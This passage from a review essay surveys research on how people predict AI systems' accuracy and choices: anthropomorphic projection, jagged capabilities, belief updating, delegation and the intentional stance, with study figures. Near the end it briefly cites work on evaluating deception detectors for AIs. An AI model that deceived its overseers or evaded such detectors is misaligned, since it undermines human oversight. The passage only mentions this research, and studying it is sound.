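About half the participants dealt with "Morgan", an AI with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The rest dealt with a "black box", which the instructions described impersonally. In the Morgan group, 34% chose the AI for everything, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The share who made the best choice was 55% with Morgan and 73% with the black box. These results are better evidence of anthropomorphic expectations than the earlier predictions are, because the experimenters varied how human the AI seemed and people's choices changed with it.

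However, these percentages come from only 117 people. Raux (2024) registered the experiment in advance as *Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs*, planning for 150–160 people in each group and predicting that fewer people would choose the black box for everything and more would make the best choice. In the first sample, of 309 people, overuse fell as predicted but the best choice became no more common. Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that many participants hadn't realised which questions were harder for people, so they ran the experiment again with the labels "grade school" and "high school". Their explanation is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the results. The evidence that impersonal wording reduces overuse is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves decisions.

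The wording may also have made people trust the AI less in general. Participants initially expected the black box to solve 75% of the easy questions, compared with 89% for Morgan. But when Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for these expectations, the difference in overuse stayed at about 20 points. The theory fits only some participants. Even in the Morgan group, most people used the AI only for the hard questions, which someone who projected fully would not do.

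### Reasonable and unreasonable mistakes

People expect an AI to find the same things hard that they do. They may also expect it to share their preferences, or to confuse only the things that a person might confuse.

Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData, matches each question to a library of answers that staff have checked. When it makes a mistake, it gives a good answer to the wrong question. One parent asked which brand of car seat to buy and got an answer about where in the car to install a seat. Another parent asked the same thing in different words and got an answer about brands of baby food.

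Dreyfuss and Raux found five such pairs of real conversations. Parents had rated the answers in each pair as equally useless, but one as a much more reasonable misunderstanding. The experimenters then showed 905 people, most of them parents, three useful answers followed by two useless ones. Half saw the reasonable mistakes and half the unreasonable ones.

Confidence in the chatbot fell in both groups, but the drop was 80% larger after the unreasonable mistakes. At the end, participants could choose a link to either the chatbot or a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen reasonable mistakes, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used it. Those percentages represent only about 15 people and 6 people, so the effect on use is much less certain than the effect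 on which link people chose.

Treating a bizarre mistake as a worse sign than an ordinary one probably made people's estimates less accurate, even though it may seem sensible. Both groups were estimating the chance that Dewey would answer a random parenting question correctly, and their averages ended up about 10 points apart, so at least one group must have been wrong on average. The more pessimistic group was probably further from the truth, since parents rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful.

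### Expecting an AI's abilities to rise and fall together

The ability model uses one level of ability for a whole subject. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, tested whether people expect a similar level of ability across subjects. They had 203 online workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions, each set on art history, video games, cities or mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and a partner's, who was either another person or an AI. Two-thirds of the participants then saw the real scores. The human and AI partners were about equally accurate on each topic.

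Without feedback, participants expected another person to beat them by 0.8 questions out of 12 and an AI to beat them by 3.0. Feedback corrected much of this, but even at the end, participants rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate people.

Participants also expected an AI's scores on the four topics to rise and fall together much more than a person's, although the real scores were about equally correlated for both. The less accurate AI partners did worse overall than participants had expected, so they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where their estimates had already been too low.

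Participants did learn something about the AI's strengths and weaknesses. A statistical model that gave the AI a separate perceived ability for each topic predicted participants' later estimates better than a model with a single perceived ability. People also don't assume that all skills go together. Vafa and colleagues found that people draw conclusions about ability in physics from ability in mathematics, but not about ability in literature.

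Kelly and colleagues assembled the AI partner in the trivia experiment from different language models, chosen separately for each topic to match the human scores, so they partly created its pattern of strengths and weaknesses. The experiment is good evidence that people are slow to learn such a pattern, but it doesn't show how often real AI systems have one.

### Does the mismatch persist?

The ChatGPT results are from 2023, and even then models differed. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) studied several families of language models and found that the models did better on questions that people find easier. But no range of questions was easy enough for the larger, more fine-tuned models to answer without error. Human difficulty therefore helped predict which of two questions a model was more likely to get right, but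 it could not guarantee a right answer to the easier one.

Later models have a different pattern of errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Google, is a benchmark of 544 prompts that should be easy for people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. Its lead author, Oran Kelly, is not the Kelly of the trivia experiment. The prompts form 136 groups, each with an original and three close variants. The team ran every prompt six times on each of 18 models, including leading ones from late 2026.

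Four people also tried each of 315 candidates for the original prompts. They were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on mathematics and symbol manipulation (76%). On the originals that made it into the final benchmark, the models averaged 83% on vision and 98% on mathematics. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the hardest categories for the models and among the easiest for people.

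A forecaster who ranked these categories by human difficulty would have got the order mostly backwards. This may be partly because the models can work through a symbolic problem in steps, but doing so helps much less if they misread a picture. When the team reduced the reasoning effort of one model, Gemini 4 Carbon, the share of groups in which it got all 16 attempts right fell from 97.5% to 55.1% in mathematics, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% in vision.

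The team's choice of prompts limits what we can infer about ordinary questions from the negative correlation. Every original prompt had to make at least one of five models fail in four attempts, and reviewers kept only prompts on which a failure would look absurd. Suppose models fail 1% of the questions people find easy and 20% of those they find hard. If a researcher collects only the failures, that difference disappears, because the models have failed every question in the collection. Zhao (2026) makes the general point in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that tests designed to expose faults don't measure how often those faults occur in use.

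Developers released 16 of the 18 models after the team had finished collecting prompts, so the team couldn't have chosen prompts to make those models fail. But different models often fail on the same prompts. In one group of four spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three caused few failures.

The human scores have limitations too. People worked without calculators or other tools, which may explain some of their mistakes. For example, three of the four people asked to list the capital letters in a sentence left one out or added one. The human and model scores also come from different sets of prompts, so only the order of the categories can be compared.

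On this benchmark, someone who saw a model fail an easy task and concluded that it was bad at easy tasks would also usually have been wrong. Under the ability model, an AI that miscounts the mugs in one picture should be likely to miscount them in similar pictures. But failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing others in the same group. For the top 12 models, 61–85% of the groups with any failure had failures on only one of the four prompts. The top five models got 96–98% of all prompts right on a single attempt, while people got 91% of the final originals right.

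The results from Oran Kelly and colleagues show that projection would mislead a forecaster on these prompts. They didn't ask anyone to predict the models' answers, so the results don't show whether people still project as much as they did in 2023.

### When human difficulty is a reasonable first guess

Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim that projection is irrational. A typical user knows little about how an AI works or what was in its training data, but a lot about what people find hard. Suppose the user's impression of how hard a task is for the AI is off by a random error with standard deviation *s*. The user also expects AI difficulty to differ from human difficulty by a random amount with standard deviation *d*. The best estimate then gives human difficulty a weight of

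*λ* = *s*² / (*s*² + *d*²).

If *s* is 30 points and *d* is 15, *λ* is 900/1,125, or 0.8, so the user should rely mostly on human difficulty. If experience with the AI reduces *s* to 5 points, *λ* falls to 25/250, or 0.1. Projection is therefore reasonable for a new user but a mistake for one who keeps relying on it after learning more about the AI.

The argument also depends on the user knowing roughly how much AI and human difficulty differ. If *d* is really 40, a new user with an *s* of 30 should give human difficulty a weight of only 900/2,500, or 0.36. A user who believes *d* is 15 will give human difficulty far too much weight.

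People could instead ignore human difficulty and use the AI's own results to judge it on each kind of task separately. This avoids false conclusions about other tasks, but it takes longer. A company that waited for results on every task might miss out on an AI that would have been useful from the start.

For some systems, human difficulty is a good guide. Dreyfuss and Raux also gave their 414 questions to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and its accuracy fell by about 3 points for every 10 points of human difficulty, almost the same as the 3.2 points participants had predicted for ChatGPT. The same predictions about Bard would have been right about the effect of difficulty but too high overall. GPT-4 got nearly all the easiest questions right, and there was only weak evidence that it did worse on harder ones.

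As Oran Kelly and colleagues point out, Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that AI systems are much less likely to reliably complete tasks that take a skilled person longer. In this case, a human measure did help to predict which tasks AI systems would fail.

One likely reason is that a longer task has more steps at which something can go wrong. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right and can't recover from a mistake, it will complete about 90% of 10-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks. The same is true of people, so human effort is probably a better guide for comparing two programming tasks of different lengths than for comparing a programming task with counting the mugs in a picture.

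## Inferring from one answer to the next

Someone who sees a chatbot solve an equation may expect it to solve similar equations but learn nothing about whether it can answer questions on Japanese literature. Vafa and colleagues call the rule behind such inferences the human generalization function. It describes how strongly a person believes that a model will answer one question correctly after seeing its answer to another.

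These beliefs affect what people use a model for. Vafa and colleagues call the resulting mix of questions the human deployment distribution. With a fixed mix, a model's accuracy depends only on which questions it gets right. When people choose the questions, the mix depends on the model too, and its accuracy in use is

Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) *t*(*x*, *f*).

Here *h*(*x* | *f*) is the probability that people give question *x* to model *f*, and *t*(*x*, *f*) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if it doesn't.

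### How a better model can do worse

Suppose one model answers every arithmetic question correctly and gets everything else wrong. A second model is perfect at arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. The second model does at least as well on every question, so it will score at least as high on any fixed test.

Suppose people now choose the questions. They work out that the first model can only do arithmetic, so they give it 100 arithmetic questions, and it gets all 100 right. They see the second model solve problems in arithmetic and multivariable calculus, assume it can do easier calculus too, and give it 100 questions of each of the three kinds. It gets 200 of the 300 right, or 67%.

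The second model gave these users 100 more right answers than the first, along with 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, they would have been better off with the first model, even though it was weaker.

Vafa and colleagues proved that this reversal is possible for any two models where one is at least as good as the other on every question, provided that the better one gets something wrong and the weaker one gets something right. The proof assumes that people ask the better model only a question it gets wrong, and the weaker model only a question it gets right. Real users are unlikely to choose that badly, so the proof doesn't establish how often a better model does worse in practice.

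### What people infer from a single answer

To measure the human generalization function, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements from people online. Each participant read a question and estimated the chance that a language model would answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. They did this for 15 pairs of questions, without knowing which model had answered. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, in subjects including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

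In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs, most participants didn't change their estimates. This is usually sensible, since a right answer about a television sitcom is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. To find more informative pairs, the experimenters ran the main survey in stages. After each stage they trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and mostly used those pairs in the next stage. The final collection therefore can't show how often people revise their beliefs in ordinary use.

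The changes in people's beliefs were fairly predictable. In a test on 492 new question pairs, BERT ranked a pair that changed beliefs above one that didn't 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A formula that used only whether the first answer was right reached 60%. Adding whether both questions came from the same task raised this to 69%. People's inferences therefore seem to follow shared patterns that depend on what the questions are about.

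Wrong answers probably have more influence than right ones. BERT predicted a 46% chance that people would revise their estimate after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Both figures are likely too high for random pairs, because the experimenters trained BERT on pairs they had picked to change beliefs.

Some of the inferences failed badly. After Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, solved a puzzle about football players who swap positions, participants became more confident that it would solve another puzzle with almost the same wording, but it got that one wrong. After it calculated an economic quantity correctly, participants expected it to get a basic arithmetic problem right, but it failed that too.

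### When mistakes are expensive

Someone who loses *α* times as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one should use a model only if its chance of being right is at least *α*/(1 + *α*). This threshold is 50% if the loss equals the gain, and 99% if the loss is 99 times the gain.

Vafa and colleagues used this to score how well people's beliefs would match the performance of eight models. For each question, the score is

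*y* *b* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

where *b* is the person's belief that the model will be right, and *y* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. They divided each model's average by the highest average it could have reached, so that a perfect match scores 1. Three of the models scored as follows:

| Threshold | Alpaca 7B | Llama-2 70B | GPT-4 |
|:---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.569 |
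| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% threshold and worst at 99%, where Alpaca, a much weaker model, came first. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people would doubt a model's wrong answers. The scores for Alpaca and GPT-4 imply that people would give both models' wrong answers slightly more than a 60% chance of being right. Chance could explain the small difference between the two, although the scores fall fairly steadily from the weaker models to the stronger ones.

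The score also ignores how many wrong answers each model gives. Someone who trusted both models equally would get fewer wrong answers from GPT-4. When Vafa and colleagues used a different measure of error, GPT-4 was still the best of the eight models at the 95% threshold and came last only at 99%.

This part of the study estimated people's beliefs with BERT and compared them with the models' answers, so nobody chose what to use a model for. All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, so the ranking can't be applied to current ones. Newer models fail less often, so misplaced trust does less harm on average, but their remaining failures can be hard to anticipate. In the Google team's benchmark of easy questions, for example, failing one prompt was only a weak sign that a model would fail close variants of it.

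### Carrying beliefs from one task to another

A user normally sees many answers from the same system. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) studied how 240 people updated their expectations of a simulated AI. Participants did ten rounds each of grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures. The experimenters scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. In each round, participants chose whether to rely on the AI, learned the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right in the next round.

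Participants who finished one task 10 points more confident in the AI started the next about 3 points more confident. Someone who finished the picture questions believing the AI was 90% accurate would therefore start the grammar task about 9 points more confident than someone who believed it was 60% accurate, although the AI was usually wrong on the grammar questions.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over from one task to another as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That standard seems too strict for a real product, since someone who knows little about a system has some reason to think that one good feature makes another more likely.

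Within a task, people revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as a standard formula implies. The formula treats a starting belief as if it came from earlier rounds. For example, if someone starts at 70% and is as sure of this as if they had seen seven successes in ten rounds, the formula gives 7/11, or about 64%, after one failure. Someone who revised half as much would say about 67%.

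The average combines two very different responses. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzes the same data and finds that 67.3% of estimates didn't change after feedback. Those that did changed by about 95% as much as the formula implies. The 95% figure leaves out every case where people should have changed their estimate and didn't, so it doesn't show that they are nearly ideal learners once they pay attention. Some participants may have changed their minds slightly and rounded to the same number, which could also explain some of the unchanged estimates in Vafa and colleagues' pilot.

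### Jagged capability

Inferring from one task to another works badly when a system's abilities are uneven, or "jagged". *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes a boundary between tasks that AI helps people do better and tasks that it makes them do worse. The boundary is jagged because tasks on opposite sides can look equally hard to a person. The study, first released in 2023, tested the version of GPT-4 available that April, so its results are now mainly of historical interest.

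The experiment involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 small tasks, such as dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders scored about 30% higher.

The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the right answer depended on details in interview notes. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got it right, compared with 70.6% of those who had GPT-4 alone and 60% of those who also received a short introduction to writing prompts. The evidence that the introduction lowered accuracy is fairly weak, since chance could produce a gap that large between the two AI groups.

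Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) attributes the errors to over-reliance on AI. This is plausible, but the main results don't show what the consultants expected of GPT-4. Consultants with AI spent less time on the problem, about 26 to 31 minutes on average compared with 38 for those without it. Some may have mispredicted GPT-4 and trusted a wrong answer. Others may have doubted the answer but decided that checking wasn't worth the effort, in which case they didn't mispredict the system.

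The experimenters had also designed the brand problem so that GPT-4 would struggle with it. A single task chosen this way can show that AI sometimes makes experts do worse, but not how often.

*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) describes other kinds of unevenness, citing research in which larger models did worse on some benchmarks and more reasoning lowered accuracy. Users therefore can't assume that a larger model, or more time to reason, will improve results on every task.

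Knowing a model's record in a subject may not help much either. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* found that general expertise in a subject didn't explain why models did much better on some prediction tasks than on others. The models' ratings of their own skill at a task were also fairly unreliable. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model can be very good on average and still hard to use well, because users can't easily tell where it is reliable.

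### Long answers and confident wording

The consultants' recommendations show why a wrong answer can be hard to spot. Graders who didn't know the right answer scored the recommendations for clarity and persuasiveness on a ten-point scale. The two groups with AI averaged 6.9 and 7.3, and the group without it averaged 5.9. The AI groups' wrong recommendations also scored higher than those of the group without AI. A manager who judged the work by how well it was argued would often have been misled.

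*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how an answer's presentation affects people's belief that it is right. Across two experiments, 301 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, a probability that participants couldn't see.

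The models' internal confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 75–78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations gave higher estimates for the right answer only 59–60% of the time. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained information about likely mistakes that the explanations didn't convey to readers.

In the second experiment, the researchers had the models express different levels of certainty and write explanations of different lengths. People were much less confident in answers that began with phrases like "I am not sure" than in those that began with "I am sure". They were also more confident in answers with longer explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest responses gave only the answer and a statement of certainty. Longer explanations didn't help people tell right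 answers from wrong ones. People were more confident in the right answer than the wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the briefest responses.

People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, but the choice of questions may explain part of this. The researchers chose many questions because the models had low confidence on them, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% right and PaLM 2 50%. Someone who expected the models to do as well as they do on ordinary questions would have guessed too high even if length and wording hadn't influenced their guess. The choice of questions can't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

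A better explanation is that most participants didn't know enough to check the content. When they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, they chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Length and wording may have been among the few clues they could use. Experts might rely on these clues less in their own fields, although the consultants with GPT-4 made more mistakes than those without it on a problem typical of their work.

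### Would people make the same errors about any unfamiliar agent?

Some of these errors probably have little to do with AI. Long before chatbots existed, psychologists had found that people revise their beliefs too cautiously. Readers might also give too much credit to a new colleague who writes long, confident memos. Steyvers and colleagues didn't include answers written by people, so their experiments can't show whether the effect of length is stronger for AI.

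Vafa and colleagues ran a small test that compared the two more directly. Participants saw answers to questions in high-school chemistry and logic without knowing which came from people and which from language models. After each answer, they estimated the chance that the same person or model would get another question right. Their estimates were better calibrated for people. When participants were confident of a right answer, for example, people were right more often than models were.

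Participants couldn't tell whether a person or a model had answered, so they can't have chosen to apply a human standard to the models. They seem to have used one general rule that happened to fit people better. The test covered only two subjects, and 15 people supplied all the human answers, so the difference might not hold more widely.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) suggests why such a rule would fit people better. People can use common sense and keep track of their own mistakes across many tasks, while current AI systems have difficulty with both. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that researchers can make the same error. When a model answers much as people do on one task, researchers may expect its performance to carry over to related tasks as a person's would. That error is anthropomorphic, but the warning doesn't establish how common it is.

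Other findings are harder to explain as anthropomorphism. Biswas and colleagues cite a study by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. They also cite Manoli and colleagues, who found that after one AI behaved harmfully, people's distrust spread to AI systems in general more than distrust of one person spread to other people. If people judged AI systems as they judge one another, distrust should spread equally in both cases. They may instead be treating AI as a single category.

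Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by showing everyone the same answers, but telling one group that a person wrote them, another that a language model did, and a third that an unfamiliar device did. If the errors come from anthropomorphism, people should generalise about the language model much as they do about the person, and differently about the device. If they generalise the same way about all three, the errors come from a habit people would apply to any agent.

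## Expecting an AI to choose as a person would

When a model does arithmetic, a forecaster can often predict its answer by working out the right one. That doesn't help when the model has to decide how much of a user's money to bet or give away, because reasonable people make different choices. The forecaster then needs some idea of what the model tends to prefer. In a study by He and colleagues, people predicting a model's choices relied heavily on what others would choose, and also on what they would choose themselves.

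### Predicting GPT-4o's economic choices

In January 2025, He and colleagues recruited 300 adults in the United States through a website for paid studies. Participants first made nine decisions of their own about taking risks, waiting for money, sharing with a stranger and playing games against other participants. They then predicted the average choice of an AI chatbot that had faced the same problems on a user's behalf. The chatbot was GPT-4o, and each accurate prediction earned ten cents. Six of the problems gave these averages:

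| Decision | People's choice | Prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's choice |
|:---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens bet out of 200, with a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times as many | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Smallest payment in 60 days preferred to 150 tokens in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
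| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Number chosen in a guessing game | 51 | 49 | 24 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 10 tokens more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if both defect. In the guessing game, players choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

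In the formula *h* + *r*(*y* − *h*), *r* is the share of the gap between the human average *h* and the AI's choice *y* that people recognise. He and colleagues estimate that *r* is between 0.08 and 0.20 across the nine problems. They call the failure to recognise the whole gap anthropomorphic projection. Their estimate ignores the direction of the differences, which matters in the first bet. People bet 32 tokens on average and GPT-4o bet 12, but the average prediction for GPT-4o was 36, further from its actual bet than people's own average. The published *r* for this problem is 0.15, but solving the formula gives −0.22.

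The sharing problem is evidence that participants weren't just guessing near the middle of the scale. The middle is 50, almost exactly what GPT-4o gave away, but participants predicted 32. In the guessing game and the prisoner's dilemma, the human averages were near the middle, so participants' predictions could reflect either guessing or projection.

Participants may have made some errors because they didn't know which model was in the experiment, and models differed. When He and colleagues gave other models the same sharing problem, GPT-4o mini gave away 31 tokens, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 89 and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave none. The average prediction of 32 would have been almost exactly right for GPT-4o mini. But not knowing the model can't explain all the errors. In the guessing game, all four models chose 34 or lower on average, while participants predicted 49. All four would have waited the extra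 month for 224 tokens or fewer, while participants predicted 282.

### Projecting one's own choices

Participants disagreed about what GPT-4o would do, and their predictions tended to follow their own choices, which He and colleagues call self-projection. They measure it with *ρ*, which is 0 if people's own choices have no bearing on their predictions. In eight of the nine problems, *ρ* was between 0.35 and 0.49, so someone whose own choice was 10 points higher than another person's typically predicted a choice 3.5 to 4.9 points higher. In the prisoner's dilemma, *ρ* was 0.15.

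If *a* is the forecaster's own choice, the full formula for their prediction is

*h* + *ρ*(*a* − *h*) + *r*(*y* − *h*).

Suppose the average person chooses 50, the AI chooses 80 and the forecaster would choose 60. With a *ρ* of 0.4 and an *r* of 0.2, the forecaster predicts

50 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 60.

Someone who would choose 40 predicts 50 − 4 + 6 = 52. Both predictions are much too low, mainly because each forecaster accounts for only 6 of the 30 points between the human average and the AI's choice. Self-projection raises one prediction and lowers the other, so it doesn't affect the average prediction of a whole group.

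Participants might have remembered their own answers and repeated them as predictions. To check, He and colleagues also asked for a prediction about sharing 200 tokens, a problem the participants had not faced. Participants who had given away 10 more tokens out of 100 predicted that GPT-4o would give away about 8.5 more out of 200. Their choices about bets were much less closely related to this prediction. People therefore seem to project a general trait, such as generosity, as well as particular answers.

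Self-projection accounts for only a small part of the error. In the problem of sharing 100 tokens, we can use the published averages and spreads to divide up the mean squared error of the predictions. About 31% comes from the average prediction being too low, 8% from self-projection and 61% from other disagreements among participants. When the stranger received two tokens for each one given, the shares were about 57%, 11% and 33%, respectively.

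In September 2025, He and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted other people's choices instead of an AI's. Self-projection was similar, with *ρ* for the AI on average 87% as large as *ρ* for people. But predictions about people were much more accurate. Participants expected others to give away 24 of 100 tokens, and the actual average was 20. The two groups took part eight months apart and differed in age, so small differences between them mean little. The gap in accuracy is large, though, and easy to explain, because a guess based on human behaviour works well for predicting people.

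Psychologists studied self-projection long before chatbots existed. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) describes experiments from 1977 in which Ross and colleagues asked Stanford students to make a choice and estimate how many of their peers would do the same. Students who chose an option tended to give higher estimates of how common it was than students who didn't, a pattern called the false consensus effect. But the effect doesn't always appear. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), 73 people alternated between making their own choices and predicting someone else's, and their own preferences did not correlate significantly with those they attributed to others. That study was about learning what other people value, so its participants may have had better evidence for their predictions.

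People who know nothing else about a group they belong to can reasonably treat their own choice as a little evidence of what other members would choose. A person's own choice is weaker evidence of what an AI would choose, but it still has some value because the AI learned from text that people wrote.

Experience with AI had no clear effect on self-projection. Among people who used AI at least two days a week, *ρ* was about 0.06 lower than among the rest, but the reduction could be as large as 0.16, so a modest benefit is possible. The 11% of participants who copied text from the page during the study made errors about 15% smaller than the others. Some of them may have pasted the questions into a chatbot, which is a reasonable way to predict what a chatbot will do.

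### How better alignment can leave a user worse off

Misprediction matters most when people let an AI choose for them. He et al. analyse this with a mathematical model of a user who can hand a decision to the AI, research it or make a default choice.

Suppose a user has to decide how much to give to a charity and has no time to research it. If they give their usual amount, they will typically be $10 away from what they would have given after doing the research. An AI will do the research but always gives $55 too much. The user recognises only a fifth of this bias, so they expect the AI to give $11 too much and don't use it.

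The developer then reduces the bias to $45. The user now expects the AI to be off by $9 and lets it decide. The AI has improved, but the user's typical error has risen from $10 to $45. Someone who knew the true bias would not have delegated to either version.

With these numbers, the AI harms the user whenever its bias is between $10 and $50. Above $50 the user doesn't use the AI, and below $10 using it is better than giving the usual amount. Partial improvements in alignment can therefore encourage people to trust an AI too soon, but this doesn't mean that developers should stop improving alignment.

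Self-projection can cause a similar mistake. Suppose an AI always gives what the average donor would want to give, and users have a *ρ* of 0.4. A user whose ideal donation is $12 above the average expects the AI to be off by only $7.20 and uses it, so their error is $12 instead of the $10 it would have been without the AI. A user whose ideal is $20 above the average expects the AI to be off by $12 and decides without it, so they end up with a smaller error than the first user despite having more unusual taste.

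The mathematical model doesn't include learning, but a real user who discovered that the AI had given away $45 too much would probably stop using it. Participants in the experiment by He and colleagues also couldn't delegate anything, so the experiment doesn't show how often such losses occur.

### Why people use a human as the model

People readily see intentions in things that have none. When the psychologists Heider and Simmel showed people an animation of moving triangles and circles, viewers described a story of pursuit, conflict and escape. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews several explanations for this habit. One is that it helped our ancestors survive, because mistaking a bush for a predator is much less dangerous than overlooking a real predator. Another is that people know their own minds better than anything else,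 so explanations based on beliefs and desires come most easily to them.

Language strengthens the impression that an AI has a mind. Users of ELIZA, an early, very simple chatbot, believed it understood them. Freire and colleagues call the tendency to see a mind behind fluent text "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds.

This research explains why people think of an AI as having a mind, but not why they expect it to have average human tastes. He and colleagues suggest that people may believe developers design AI to behave like humans, or may fall back on a familiar default because the prediction is hard. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't vary what participants knew about the AI or, as Dreyfuss and Raux did, how human it seemed.

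### Predicting from goals and beliefs

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. An opponent could trace the electricity through its circuits (the physical stance), follow the steps of its program (the design stance), or assume that it wants to win and look for its best move (the intentional stance). The best chess computers were already too complicated for the first two, so an opponent had to rely on the third.

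A forecaster who takes the intentional stance assumes that a system acts rationally on its goals and information, but not that it has human tastes. Dennett imagines applying the stance to creatures on another planet that share no particular human habits or pleasures, and calls this "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing". The resulting predictions can fail if the system has a design flaw or if the forecaster is wrong about its goals or information.

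A forecaster who assumes that an AI system is rational still has to guess its goal, including how generous or cautious it will be. Suppose a forecaster assumes that GPT-4o will try to earn its user as many tokens as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, this forecaster predicts no cooperation, which is much closer to the actual 10% than the participants' 51%. But the same forecaster expects GPT-4o to give nothing to a stranger, when it gave away almost half. They also expect it to bet everything in both gambles, since each token bet returns an average of 1.05 tokens in one and 1.25 in the other. GPT-4o bet only 12% in the first and 62% in the second.

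People can mispredict an AI system by expecting it to be rational when it isn't. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a three-person version of the guessing game, in which everyone chooses 0 if they all reason perfectly and expect the others to do the same. The students chose 29 on average against other people and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who chose 0 was 4% against people and 15% against the AIs. Most of those who chose 0 against the AIs said they expected the AIs to reason their way to 0 or to cooperate.

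Both AIs, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, had chosen 50, so the students who chose 0 were wrong to expect the AIs to be more rational than people. This is the opposite mistake from anthropomorphic projection. These students still won, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who both choose 50. Students always played against people first, which weakens the comparison because they may have learned from practice. Without the one session that began with the human version of this game, the difference in average choices was no longer significant.

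Newer models fit the intentional stance better. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether one number, interpreted as a model's degree of belief, could predict its answers to many different questions. In one test, they gave models a patient's details and asked how likely kidney disease was, whether to order a test and whether to accept a bet on the result. They asked 16 questions about each of 500 patients, and did the same with a social deduction game and the results of social science experiments.

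A statistical program inferred the belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, it ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After learning from two of the subjects, it could also predict decisions in the third. Weaker models were much less consistent and often more reluctant to act when the same decision was framed as a bet.

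These results support the intentional stance more for attributing beliefs than for attributing tastes. In 12 of the 13 decisions, the question gave the payoffs, how much worse one mistake was than another, or how sure the model should be before acting. The participants studied by He and colleagues lacked this kind of information about goals. Smolin and Wilder also used a program that had seen the model's answers to related questions, which ordinary users may not have seen.

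An inferred belief may not last beyond one conversation. In two models that Smolin and Wilder examined more closely, about half the variation in probabilities for the same case depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to write first. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), the intentional stance is often useful for language models, but changes in context easily change their beliefs. Models may also treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

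### Characters learned from human text

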